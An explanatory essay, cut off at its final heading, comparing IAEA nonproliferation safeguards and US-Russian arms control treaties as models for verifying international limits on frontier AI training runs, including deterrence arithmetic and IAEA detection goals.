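# Nuclear nonproliferation or superpower arms control as the model for verifying limits on frontier AI

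## Two kinds of nuclear verification, and what would be verified in AI

Nuclear verification checks whether states keep their promises about nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them. It has two largely separate traditions. In one, an international agency inspects the civilian nuclear industries of countries that have promised never to build a bomb. In the other, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), which each already had thousands of warheads, counted each other's missiles and bombers. People who want states to agree on limits for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from both traditions because, as with nuclear weapons, a government that holds back would want to know that its rival is holding back too.

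### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Nonproliferation means stopping states that lack nuclear weapons from getting them. The treaty lets the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all already tested a bomb, keep their weapons, though they agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that almost all the states without nuclear weapons in 1968 joined on those terms and did not develop them afterwards. Four countries have built bombs outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left.

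The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does the checking. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The inspections, accounting and surveillance under these agreements are called safeguards. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors check the declaration. Much of this work is simple. Baker describes inspectors counting items, measuring them and tipping cans of material to test their weight. They also send samples to laboratories, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

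Inspectors track the material rather than the bomb designs because getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a weapon. Both are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. However, a power programme needs much of the same equipment. Engineers can rearrange the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel so that they enrich it further for a bomb, so an inspector who finds a centrifuge hall has learned little until he knows what comes out of it. The IAEA sets numerical goals for how much missing material its inspectors should detect, and how soon.

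A declaration can also be accurate and still leave something out. After the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access beyond declared sites.

### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

Unlike nonproliferation, arms control applies to states that already have nuclear weapons, which agree to limit their number or type. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, and a series of agreements followed over the next four decades. The limits below are from Mayhew and colleagues, listed with the year each agreement was signed.

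| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | How each side checked the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Missile defences: two sites of up to 100 interceptors each, later one site | Its own satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | No new building of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | The same |
| SALT II | 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | The same |
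| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Elimination of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, on-site inspections, monitors at missile plants |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections, monitors at missile plants |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | No measures of its own; the parties relied on START I's |
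| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with caps on launchers | Satellites, data exchanges, notifications, inspections |

Each side wanted to be sure that the other could not destroy its forces in one surprise strike and would not race ahead while the agreement lasted. Negotiators therefore counted the missiles, submarines and bombers that could be used to launch an attack. They mostly counted warheads indirectly, by agreeing on how many each missile would be treated as carrying, and they left out warheads in storage because nobody could use those in a first strike. Verification was easier because missile silos are large enough to photograph from space.

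The parties verified compliance themselves, without an international agency. At first they relied on satellites and spies. Under the INF Treaty they let in each other's officials, some of whom stayed. Baker describes teams of 30 monitors who lived beside missile assembly plants on the other side's territory, watched the perimeter and examined anything leaving the gate that was big enough to hold a banned missile.

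New START was the last in the series of US-Russian nuclear arms treaties. It allowed each country to deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 launchers and to own 800 launchers in all. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit of 800 guarded against a sudden build-up from idle stock. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges twice a year. The two governments also notified each other when they moved a weapon, sending more than 25,000 such notices over the treaty's lifetime, as Matt Korda of the Federation told Arizona Public Radio (2026).

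The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for one more year. President Trump told a reporter he liked the idea, but according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* the United States never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Association's Daryl Kimball complained in September that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). Superpower arms control, as a model for AI, therefore has a long record but no treaty in force that limits the two largest arsenals.

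### Inside a state and between states

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls the two traditions *intra*-state and *inter*-state verification. In the first, IAEA inspectors look inside a country to determine whether its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control requires the second, in which the parties to an agreement compare each other's observed behaviour with limits they have all accepted. Inter-state verification has no standard form, and can be as intrusive as the monitors at the missile plants or entirely remote, like the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

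The label "intra-state" describes where IAEA inspectors look more than whom they work for, because their inspections also serve other states, which want to know that their neighbour has no bomb. Other differences between the two kinds of verification seem to matter as much. The IAEA is a third party, while the Americans and Russians inspected each other on equal terms. A safeguarded state is allowed no nuclear weapons, while New START allowed each side 1,550, so verification only had to show that neither had more. The level of trust differed too. The Stimson Center contrasts the motto of US-Soviet arms control, "trust but verify", with the inspectors' refrain of "never trust, just verify".

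Panda and McKeon observe that AI thinkers who borrow from nuclear history often "appear to flow freely between both" nonproliferation and arms control. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *We need AI treaties*, for example, the speaker explains how nuclear non-proliferation came about by saying that adversaries had to verify the number of warheads and know whether a device was for a weapon or a power plant. Different people solved these two problems under different treaties, the first through START and the second through the IAEA. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* takes its precedent for checking computers entirely from arms control, citing the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory. Baker describes the two traditions separately but groups both, along with the test bans, under nuclear arms control.

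Some of this mixing is reasonable. Both traditions rest on declarations that inspectors then check, and a limit on AI would have features of each. It would apply inside private companies' data centres, as safeguards apply inside power stations, and its most important members would be rivals monitoring each other, as in the START treaties. But mixing the two causes trouble in deciding how good the checking must be, because there they have different aims.

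### What a frontier training run is

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it computes for a given input. To set the weights, training software feeds the model a large amount of text or other data, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Developers measure the total computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which rules apply.

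A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as any so far. It occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece by researchers who argue that states could halt such training.

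An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A foreign government may be able to notice a power supply that large. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say that states can learn the broad outlines of a rival's investment in computing and power without its help, but can't see the details of what the chips are computing unless the rival cooperates.

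A training run produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running a model for users, called inference, uses much the same chips as training.

Most proposals for verification begin with chips because they are physical objects that must be made, shipped and installed, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN board adds that supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Chips would thus take the place of uranium and plutonium in safeguards, as the scarce input that every developer needs. The comparison is imperfect because chips give off no telltale radiation, and even a complete count of them would not show whether they had been used for training or inference.

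### Covert runs, and the agreement that does not exist

A covert run is a training run that breaks an agreement and is hidden from the other parties. A state could put the chips in an undeclared facility, which inspectors do not know about, or train inside a declared data centre and pass the work off as inference. The Mint piece expects an evader to need some such cover story for a long time, and counts this in favour of a pause. Harack and colleagues are deliberately more pessimistic. They assume that developers will learn to spread one run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

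Even so, they conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN board reports that the most optimistic experts think the necessary hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

No binding agreement between states limits training runs yet, so strictly speaking nobody can carry out a covert one. As of late November 2026, the closest equivalent was a set of understandings between the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says that neither has any means of enforcement or verification, and declines to call them arms control. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again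 in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did agree that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but this does not limit the size of the models anyone may train.

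Limits on training exist only as drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, have drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by Washington and Beijing would restrict the scale of training, with FLOP thresholds and a system for tracking AI chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, is more cautious and argues that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research, testing and talks with the authorities.

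If the politics changed and such a draft became a treaty, its negotiators would have to decide how likely inspectors must be to catch a covert run, and how quickly. Nuclear safeguards inspectors try to detect the loss of enough material for a single bomb. American and Soviet negotiators wanted only to catch militarily significant violations, meaning those large enough to change the balance before the other side could respond. Mayhew and colleagues note that each government first decided for itself what counted as "significant" and what chance of detection was "acceptable". Which of these traditions should set the required chance and speed of detection for AI?

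Nonproliferation safeguards are the better benchmark for both. A good, though incomplete, reason is that a covert training run resembles a country's first bomb. This resemblance does not determine how large a run should count as a violation, on what terms rival powers would accept inspections, or what remains to be done once a finished model has spread.

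## Why a first bomb counts for more than an extra warhead

The case for holding AI agreements to the standards of nonproliferation rests on what a cheat would gain. It has four premises:

1. The more a state would gain from an undetected violation, the more likely and the faster detection has to be.
2. Between states whose nuclear arsenals are large and able to survive an attack, a few hidden warheads gain very little.
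3. A country's first bomb gains it a great deal.
4. A covert frontier training run could gain as much as a first bomb.

If all four are true, a test strict enough for Washington and Moscow would be too loose for AI, because it was designed for violations that hardly mattered.

The people who hold these premises do not all share the same position. Rose Gottemoeller (2010), in *The New START Treaty*, her statement to the Senate as the treaty's chief American negotiator, relied on the first two and discussed only missiles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave good evidence that nuclear weapons greatly benefit their owners, then used the same evidence to doubt that a lead in AI would bring as much benefit. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks it possible that a large lead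 in AI would be lasting and decisive, but concludes that the leader would therefore have little reason to accept any monitoring.

### What a few hidden warheads are worth

American officials have long judged arms treaties by whether the United States could detect "militarily significant" violations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, this test goes back at least to the SALT talks of the 1970s, when the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident it could detect such violations in time to respond. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the debate over the INF Treaty, adds that the ability to detect and respond also deters the other side from cheating.

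Officials in the Reagan administration thought this test was too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow appeared to violate treaties at will. Their new standard, "effective verification", therefore covered lesser violations too. But the two standards sounded much alike when the administration had to defend an actual treaty. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, testified in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any period without a real chance that the Americans would notice.

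The clearest explanation of why a few extra warheads do not matter came in the hearings on New START. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, testified on 20 July 2010 that the United States planned to keep 14 missile submarines, up to 420 land-based missiles and up to 60 nuclear bombers (U.S. Strategic Command, *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee*, 2010). Even if Russia cheated on a large scale, submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive, so the United States could still retaliate. It could also respond by loading many more warheads onto its own missiles and bombers, which the Russians apparently could not do, according to Fox News' *US concludes that Russian cheating on nuclear arms treaty would not harm US security*. A State Department report to Congress that month called the benefits to Russia of cheating "questionable" (The Washington Times, 2010).

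General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, agreed that Russian cheating would have little if any effect. Senator John McCain found this absurd and asked him what the point of a treaty was in that case. Chilton explained that he meant only the effect on his ability to retaliate, and said inspections would reveal it if Russia doubled or tripled its weapons. Miller added that the United States would consider any cheating "significant politically". Their claim was narrower than McCain thought. They were saying that cheating small enough to escape the inspectors would not affect America's ability to retaliate, and that cheating on a much larger scale would be hard to hide.

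The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written while the Soviet Union still existed, argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that nothing had deterred them. Its leading example is the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union developed in breach of SALT II. But the United States knew about the SS-25, so the example shows a weak response more than weak detection, and the risk of detection cannot deter violations unless they have consequences. The Congressional Research Service describes a common view at the time that the United States would not respond to Soviet violations even if it caught them, because it lacked either the military means or the political will.

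### How likely detection has to be

Gottemoeller told the senators that cheating is best deterred when detection is likely and the cheater has little to gain and potentially a lot to lose. A short calculation shows how these three factors trade off.

Suppose that a state expects to gain G from a violation if nobody detects it, and to lose L if somebody does. L includes any penalty and whatever the other parties do to strengthen themselves in reply. Let p be the probability of detection, and suppose that detection comes early enough to cancel the gain, for instance because inspectors find a bomb programme before it has produced a bomb. The average value of cheating is then

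(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which happens when p is greater than G / (G + L).

If detection comes too late, the state keeps its gain and also suffers the loss. Cheating is then worth G − p × L, so inspection deters it only if p is greater than G / L. Since p cannot be more than 1, no amount of inspection will deter cheating if G is at least as large as L. The table uses invented figures to show both cases for a loss of 10. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters.

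| Gain from cheating (G) | Detection needed if it comes in time | Detection needed if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 9 | 47% | 90% |
| 90 | 90% | Impossible |

When the gain from cheating is small, it barely matters whether detection is early or late. A few hidden warheads belong in the top row, so modest and rather slow verification can deter them. A first bomb belongs near the bottom, where the speed of detection matters even more than its probability. With a gain of 90, even if inspectors were certain to discover every violation eventually, cheating would still be worthwhile unless they discovered more than eight in nine violations in time.

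Daley makes the same point about AI without the arithmetic. He writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants checks during training.

The calculation omits, among other things, that the loss may depend on the gain. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, yet can hardly force it to do anything on matters it cares about. A state that finishes a bomb in secret gains G and also makes it harder for others to impose L. If others can only stop a violation, not punish it, then L is zero and only certain detection would deter.

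The burden of hiding a violation lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it. A cheat may have to build secret facilities and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, may end up less confident that the hidden weapons work. If hiding imposes a burden C whether or not inspectors find anything, the chance of detection needed falls to (G − C) / (G + L). With C at 10 and the same loss as before, deterring a violation worth 90 still takes an 80% chance of detection, but a violation worth 1 would leave the cheat worse off even without inspectors.

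American policy came close to that last case in 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told senators that the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty needed no detailed verification measures. He said neither side had an interest in evading limits that only recorded reductions each had already decided to make.

### What happens as arsenals approach zero

Whether a violation is militarily significant depends on how many weapons the other side has. Around 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became President Kennedy's science adviser, drew a curve showing how much inspection is required for a given number of weapons on each side. The curve is low when both sides keep thousands of weapons and climbs steeply as they approach zero, because the same hidden stock matters more. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3% to New START's limit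 of 1,550 and 50% to a limit of 100. If everyone else had disarmed, they would give their owner a monopoly.

Inspectors also have more work to do when smaller violations are significant. For example, a state might secretly load extra warheads on some of its 100 missiles, and inspectors might open missiles at random to check. If only a violation involving ten or more missiles is significant, they need to open 20 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads. If a single missile is significant, they need to open 90.

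Both supporters and opponents of arms control have accepted that verification matters more when there are fewer warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, which attacks that treaty, quotes this view approvingly. It adds that START I's inspections were designed to give some confidence that cheating would not be significant under a limit of 6,000 warheads, and were never meant for a world moving towards zero.

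If an arms control treaty set the limit at zero, inspectors would have to catch a single bomb, which the IAEA already tries to do in countries that have promised to have none. The "militarily significant" test used in arms control is therefore as strict as the nonproliferation standard when one weapon is enough to be significant. A negotiator who started from the American arms control tradition and believed that one covert training run could upset the balance would end up asking for something very like IAEA safeguards.

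This also partly answers the objection that models based on the IAEA may not suit AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 raised this concern because private companies are developing AI and its risks are uncertain and spread across civilian and military life. They may be right that an IAEA-style institution would work badly for AI. But a very different kind of agreement would still need to settle how likely and how fast detection should be, and the answer would still depend on what a cheat stood to gain.

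Real treaties have followed this logic only loosely. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University brought together about 60 people for two days to work with its databases on arms control. One result was a study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, which asks whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. The researchers scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six things:

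- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections happen automatically or the inspected state can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the treaty provides for satellites and other national intelligence

They gave the first two the most weight and the last two the least.

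Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but scores vary widely within each group. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics at the time of negotiation explains such cases better than the danger of the weapon.

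The highest scores went to superpower arms control treaties: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme got 48.82, the highest score for an agreement aimed at preventing a first bomb. The scores measure how many kinds of access inspectors have, not how small a violation they are supposed to catch or how soon, so a lower score doesn't mean that nonproliferation is less strict. The United States could tolerate its inspectors in Russia missing a few warheads, even with excellent access, but inspectors in Iran could not be allowed to miss a single bomb.

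The scores also don't follow Wiesner's curve. The warhead limit fell by about three quarters between START I and New START, and the score fell slightly too. Part of the reason, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the United States had spent 15 years counting Russian missiles and had become much less worried that some were hidden. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was also still far from zero. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by agreed events more readily than deep access to systems and training data, but governments may well need more verification than they will accept.

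### Would a covert training run gain as much as a bomb?

The choice of benchmark depends mostly on the premise about AI, which is the weakest of the four. If a covert training run gained only a few months' advantage in commercial software, the benchmark in the top row of the table would be enough.

In the most dramatic version of the argument, the first country with a superhuman system could dominate all others. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems, and quotes a report that likens the weapon's owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Winter-Levy associates the idea of complete dominance with writers such as Dan Hendrycks. "Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes lessons from both nuclear deterrence and non-proliferation,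 according to his interviewer at Lawfare.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that nuclear weapons would get in the way. Their argument starts from the second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. A state that has this ability cannot easily be forced to give up something vital, however rich or advanced its opponent. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits to what Washington can make Moscow do. An AI lead would bring dominance only if it removed the rival's second strike, and they see three ways to do that:

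- **Destroy every weapon at once.** A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding most of them is not enough. The attacker would have to locate all the submarines, mobile launchers and silos at the same time.
- **Disable the systems that carry the order to fire.** Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the country has already been destroyed.
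- **Shoot down the missiles that remain.** Winter-Levy cites a possible American system, at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

The defender has cheap countermeasures at each step, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster, and none of them requires an equally good AI. The attacker can never test the whole operation in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and whether he would be certain enough to act.

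They also note that the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 but did not use them to impose its will on the Soviet Union, and that it later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority. The Modern War Institute essay adds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy, and that better AI will help states hide their weapons as well as find them. It concludes that any decisive lead would probably be brief and hard to recognise.

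These are strong arguments against expecting automatic dominance. They are less strong as arguments for a looser standard of detection, for several reasons.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves make an exception for AI that improves faster than the threatened states can adapt. They worry especially about improvements in analysing intelligence that a state already collects, because rivals would not see them coming as they would new sensors across an ocean or a huge missile defence system. A covert run would create this situation, since a rival that did not know about the model would have no particular reason to start hiding its launchers better. The February roundtable's report raises a related danger, that AI might erode some countries' ability to retaliate and press them to use their weapons before they lose them.

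Nuclear deterrence also protects only the nine countries that have the bomb. A country with a large AI lead could gain great economic and military advantages over every country that lacks the bomb, without threatening Russian or Chinese submarines. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of competition could bypass nuclear weapons even against nuclear powers, although he thinks sanctions and cyber operations have a poor record of coercing such states.

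If the American nuclear monopoly shows that a lead in AI would gain little, it also shows that the first bomb in history gained little, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments can relax about new nuclear states. The better reading is that a first bomb mainly provides protection. North Korea's bomb did not let it dominate anyone, but it made the country very hard to coerce. The comparison with AI has a gap here, because the states most able to carry out a covert frontier run, the United States and China, already have that protection. Secret AI would instead bring them wealth, military superiority or, in the extreme case, an escape from the other's deterrent. Such a gain could be as large as a first bomb's, but the history of first bombs does not show whether it would be.

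### Planning for the worst case

If the size of the gain is so uncertain, designing an agreement around the most frightening possibility could be a mistake. Panda and McKeon's first lesson for AI is a warning against doing so. They observe that the greater a technology's consequences, the harder it is for governments to disregard the worst outcomes, and American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the equivalent fears are that a superintelligence will escape control or that an adversary will cross a key threshold first.

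Daley shows the harm this can do. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a measurement. Opponents of a ban also stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was true, but how far a country could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Someone who wants to block an AI agreement will be able to do the same by describing one ingenious evasion after another and demanding certainty against each.

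Without an agreement, countries are also more likely to assume the worst about each other. Chilton told the senators that without inspections he would have to assume the worst about Russian forces, which could mean keeping more warheads than he needed.

A strict standard can be justified without assuming the worst case. If, in the table's terms, a covert run has a one in ten chance of being worth 90 and a nine in ten chance of being worth 1, the average gain is 9.9. With a loss of 10, the detection needed is about 50% if it comes in time. That is well below the 90% needed in the worst case, but more than five times what is needed for a few hidden warheads. If detection comes too late, the requirement rises to 99%. A modest chance of a very large gain is therefore enough to rule out the relaxed standard, and it makes faster detection the most valuable improvement.

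Deterrence depends on how much the would-be cheat expects to gain. Winter-Levy and Lalwani may be right that an AI lead would disappoint its owner, but a leader who doesn't believe this will still be tempted to cheat. They advise governments to be careful with talk of racing to build a wonder weapon, mainly because it could worsen nuclear competition. Such talk also raises the gain a rival expects from a secret training run, so any agreement would need a higher chance of detecting one.

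## How nuclear safeguards set their detection goals

IAEA inspectors apply the strict standard of nonproliferation using five figures: how much missing nuclear material matters, how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts, how soon inspectors should notice the loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how many false alarms they can accept.

The safeguards agreements behind these figures are much vaguer. They follow one model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes its objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for a weapon or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to show where missing plutonium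 went. The objective also includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection", as *Unsafeguardable* quotes it.

The objective does not define "timely" or "significant" numerically. The IAEA set the numbers later, and most of them are in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*.

### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%, the lowest level that counts as highly enriched. These amounts allow for losses in processing and machining, so they differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

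Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The timeliness goal is the longest delay the IAEA aims to allow between a diversion and its detection. The goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
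| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The significant quantity is larger for low-enriched uranium than for highly enriched uranium, and inspectors have longer to detect a diversion, because a state has to enrich the material further and loses some of the uranium-235 in the waste. The significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, which in reactor fuel enriched to 4% means nearly two tonnes of uranium.

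The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built its conversion plant, practised on substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb, so that it lacks only the nuclear metal. A less prepared state would need longer. The IAEA also leaves out the time that even a fully prepared state would need to move the material and assemble the device.

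In 2001 the IAEA's rule was that the permitted delay in detection should roughly match the conversion time. The two match for used fuel and low-enriched uranium, but not for the most dangerous materials. Plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days to convert, while the permitted delay is a month. A well-prepared state that took the metal the day after an inspection could therefore finish the bomb parts before the inspectors came back, and the inspectors would still have met their goal. Since late detection does little to deter a first bomb, the one-month goal is weaker than it looks.

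Timeliness goals address abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once. A state could instead take 22 grams of plutonium a day and have 8 kg after a year. The IAEA's separate goal for gradual diversion is that inspectors should be able to conclude, for each accounting period, that nobody has removed a significant quantity.

### From a goal to a number of inspections

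The timeliness goal determines how often inspectors visit. A goal of one month means about 12 checks a year, three months means four, and a year means one. Seals reduce the work because inspectors do not need to recount fuel in a reactor core that has stayed sealed since their last visit.

The detection probability determines how much inspectors check each time. The IAEA commonly uses 90% for a high level of verification, 50% for medium and 20% for low, though the 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary had only the high and low levels. Inspectors use a short formula to convert the chosen percentage into a sample size.

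Suppose that a store holds 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans, and will probably replace the contents with something that looks similar. Let N be the number of cans, d the number the diverter empties, n the number the inspectors open and β the chance they accept of missing the diversion. The chance that any one emptied can escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

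n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

rounded up to a whole number. With N = 100 and d = 4, the results are as follows.

| Detection probability | Accepted chance of missing it (β) | Cans to check | Exact chance of picking an emptied can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 44 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16 | 51% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 6 | 22% |

The last column differs slightly because the formula is an approximation. Inspectors don't put a can back and risk drawing it again, so they do a little better than the formula predicts.

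The number of checks grows in proportion to the stock. With 1,000 such cans, the diverter still needs to take only four, and inspectors have to open 438 to keep a 90% chance of detecting the diversion. Larger cans also make diversion harder to detect, because the diverter needs fewer of them.

A diverter could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans, which also adds up to 8 kg. By the formula, inspectors would then need to open only three cans, but each can would be just 4% short, and a quick radiation reading might not detect the loss. The IAEA therefore plans for items missing all or most of their material, items missing part of it and items missing only a small fraction. Inspectors divide their sample, making quick checks on many items and careful measurements on a few.

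The chance of detection depends partly on how reliably the instrument recognises a dummy can. If inspectors check 44 cans but their instrument recognises a dummy only 80% of the time, the chance falls from about 90% to 82%. The IAEA warns that, for this reason, the real probability may be lower than the chosen level.

A 20% chance of detection adds up over repeated inspections. If inspectors drew a fresh sample every month, and the cans stayed empty, they would have a 49% chance of finding the diversion within three months and 93% within a year. A state that took plutonium metal would have had its bomb parts long before then. Low probabilities suit material that takes a long time to convert, because inspectors have time for several attempts.

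A state knows when regular visits are coming. If it has two similar plants, it could move cans from one to the other before each inspection so that the IAEA counted the same plutonium twice. Inspectors respond by visiting both plants at once, or by arriving on random dates at short notice. But random visits can miss a diversion. If the evidence lasts for a month, a single visit on a random day of the year has a one in 12 chance of falling within that month. Inspectors would need eight such visits for a 50% chance of catching the diversion and 27 for 90%. Twelve evenly spaced visits would be certain to include one in that month, but the state could prepare for them.

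States also limited how much inspection they would accept. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed to do the job, and caps them in person-days, each a visit of up to eight hours by one inspector. Reactors and sealed stores may receive up to 50 a year. For other plants with plutonium, the annual ceiling is 30 times the square root of the plant's plutonium in kilograms, measured as the amount it holds or the amount it processes in a year, whichever is greater, but the ceiling is never less than 450. The 200 kg in the example would allow 450 person-days in a working plant but only 50 in a sealed store. The detection goals therefore have to fit within inspection limits that states negotiated.

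### When the plutonium is a liquid

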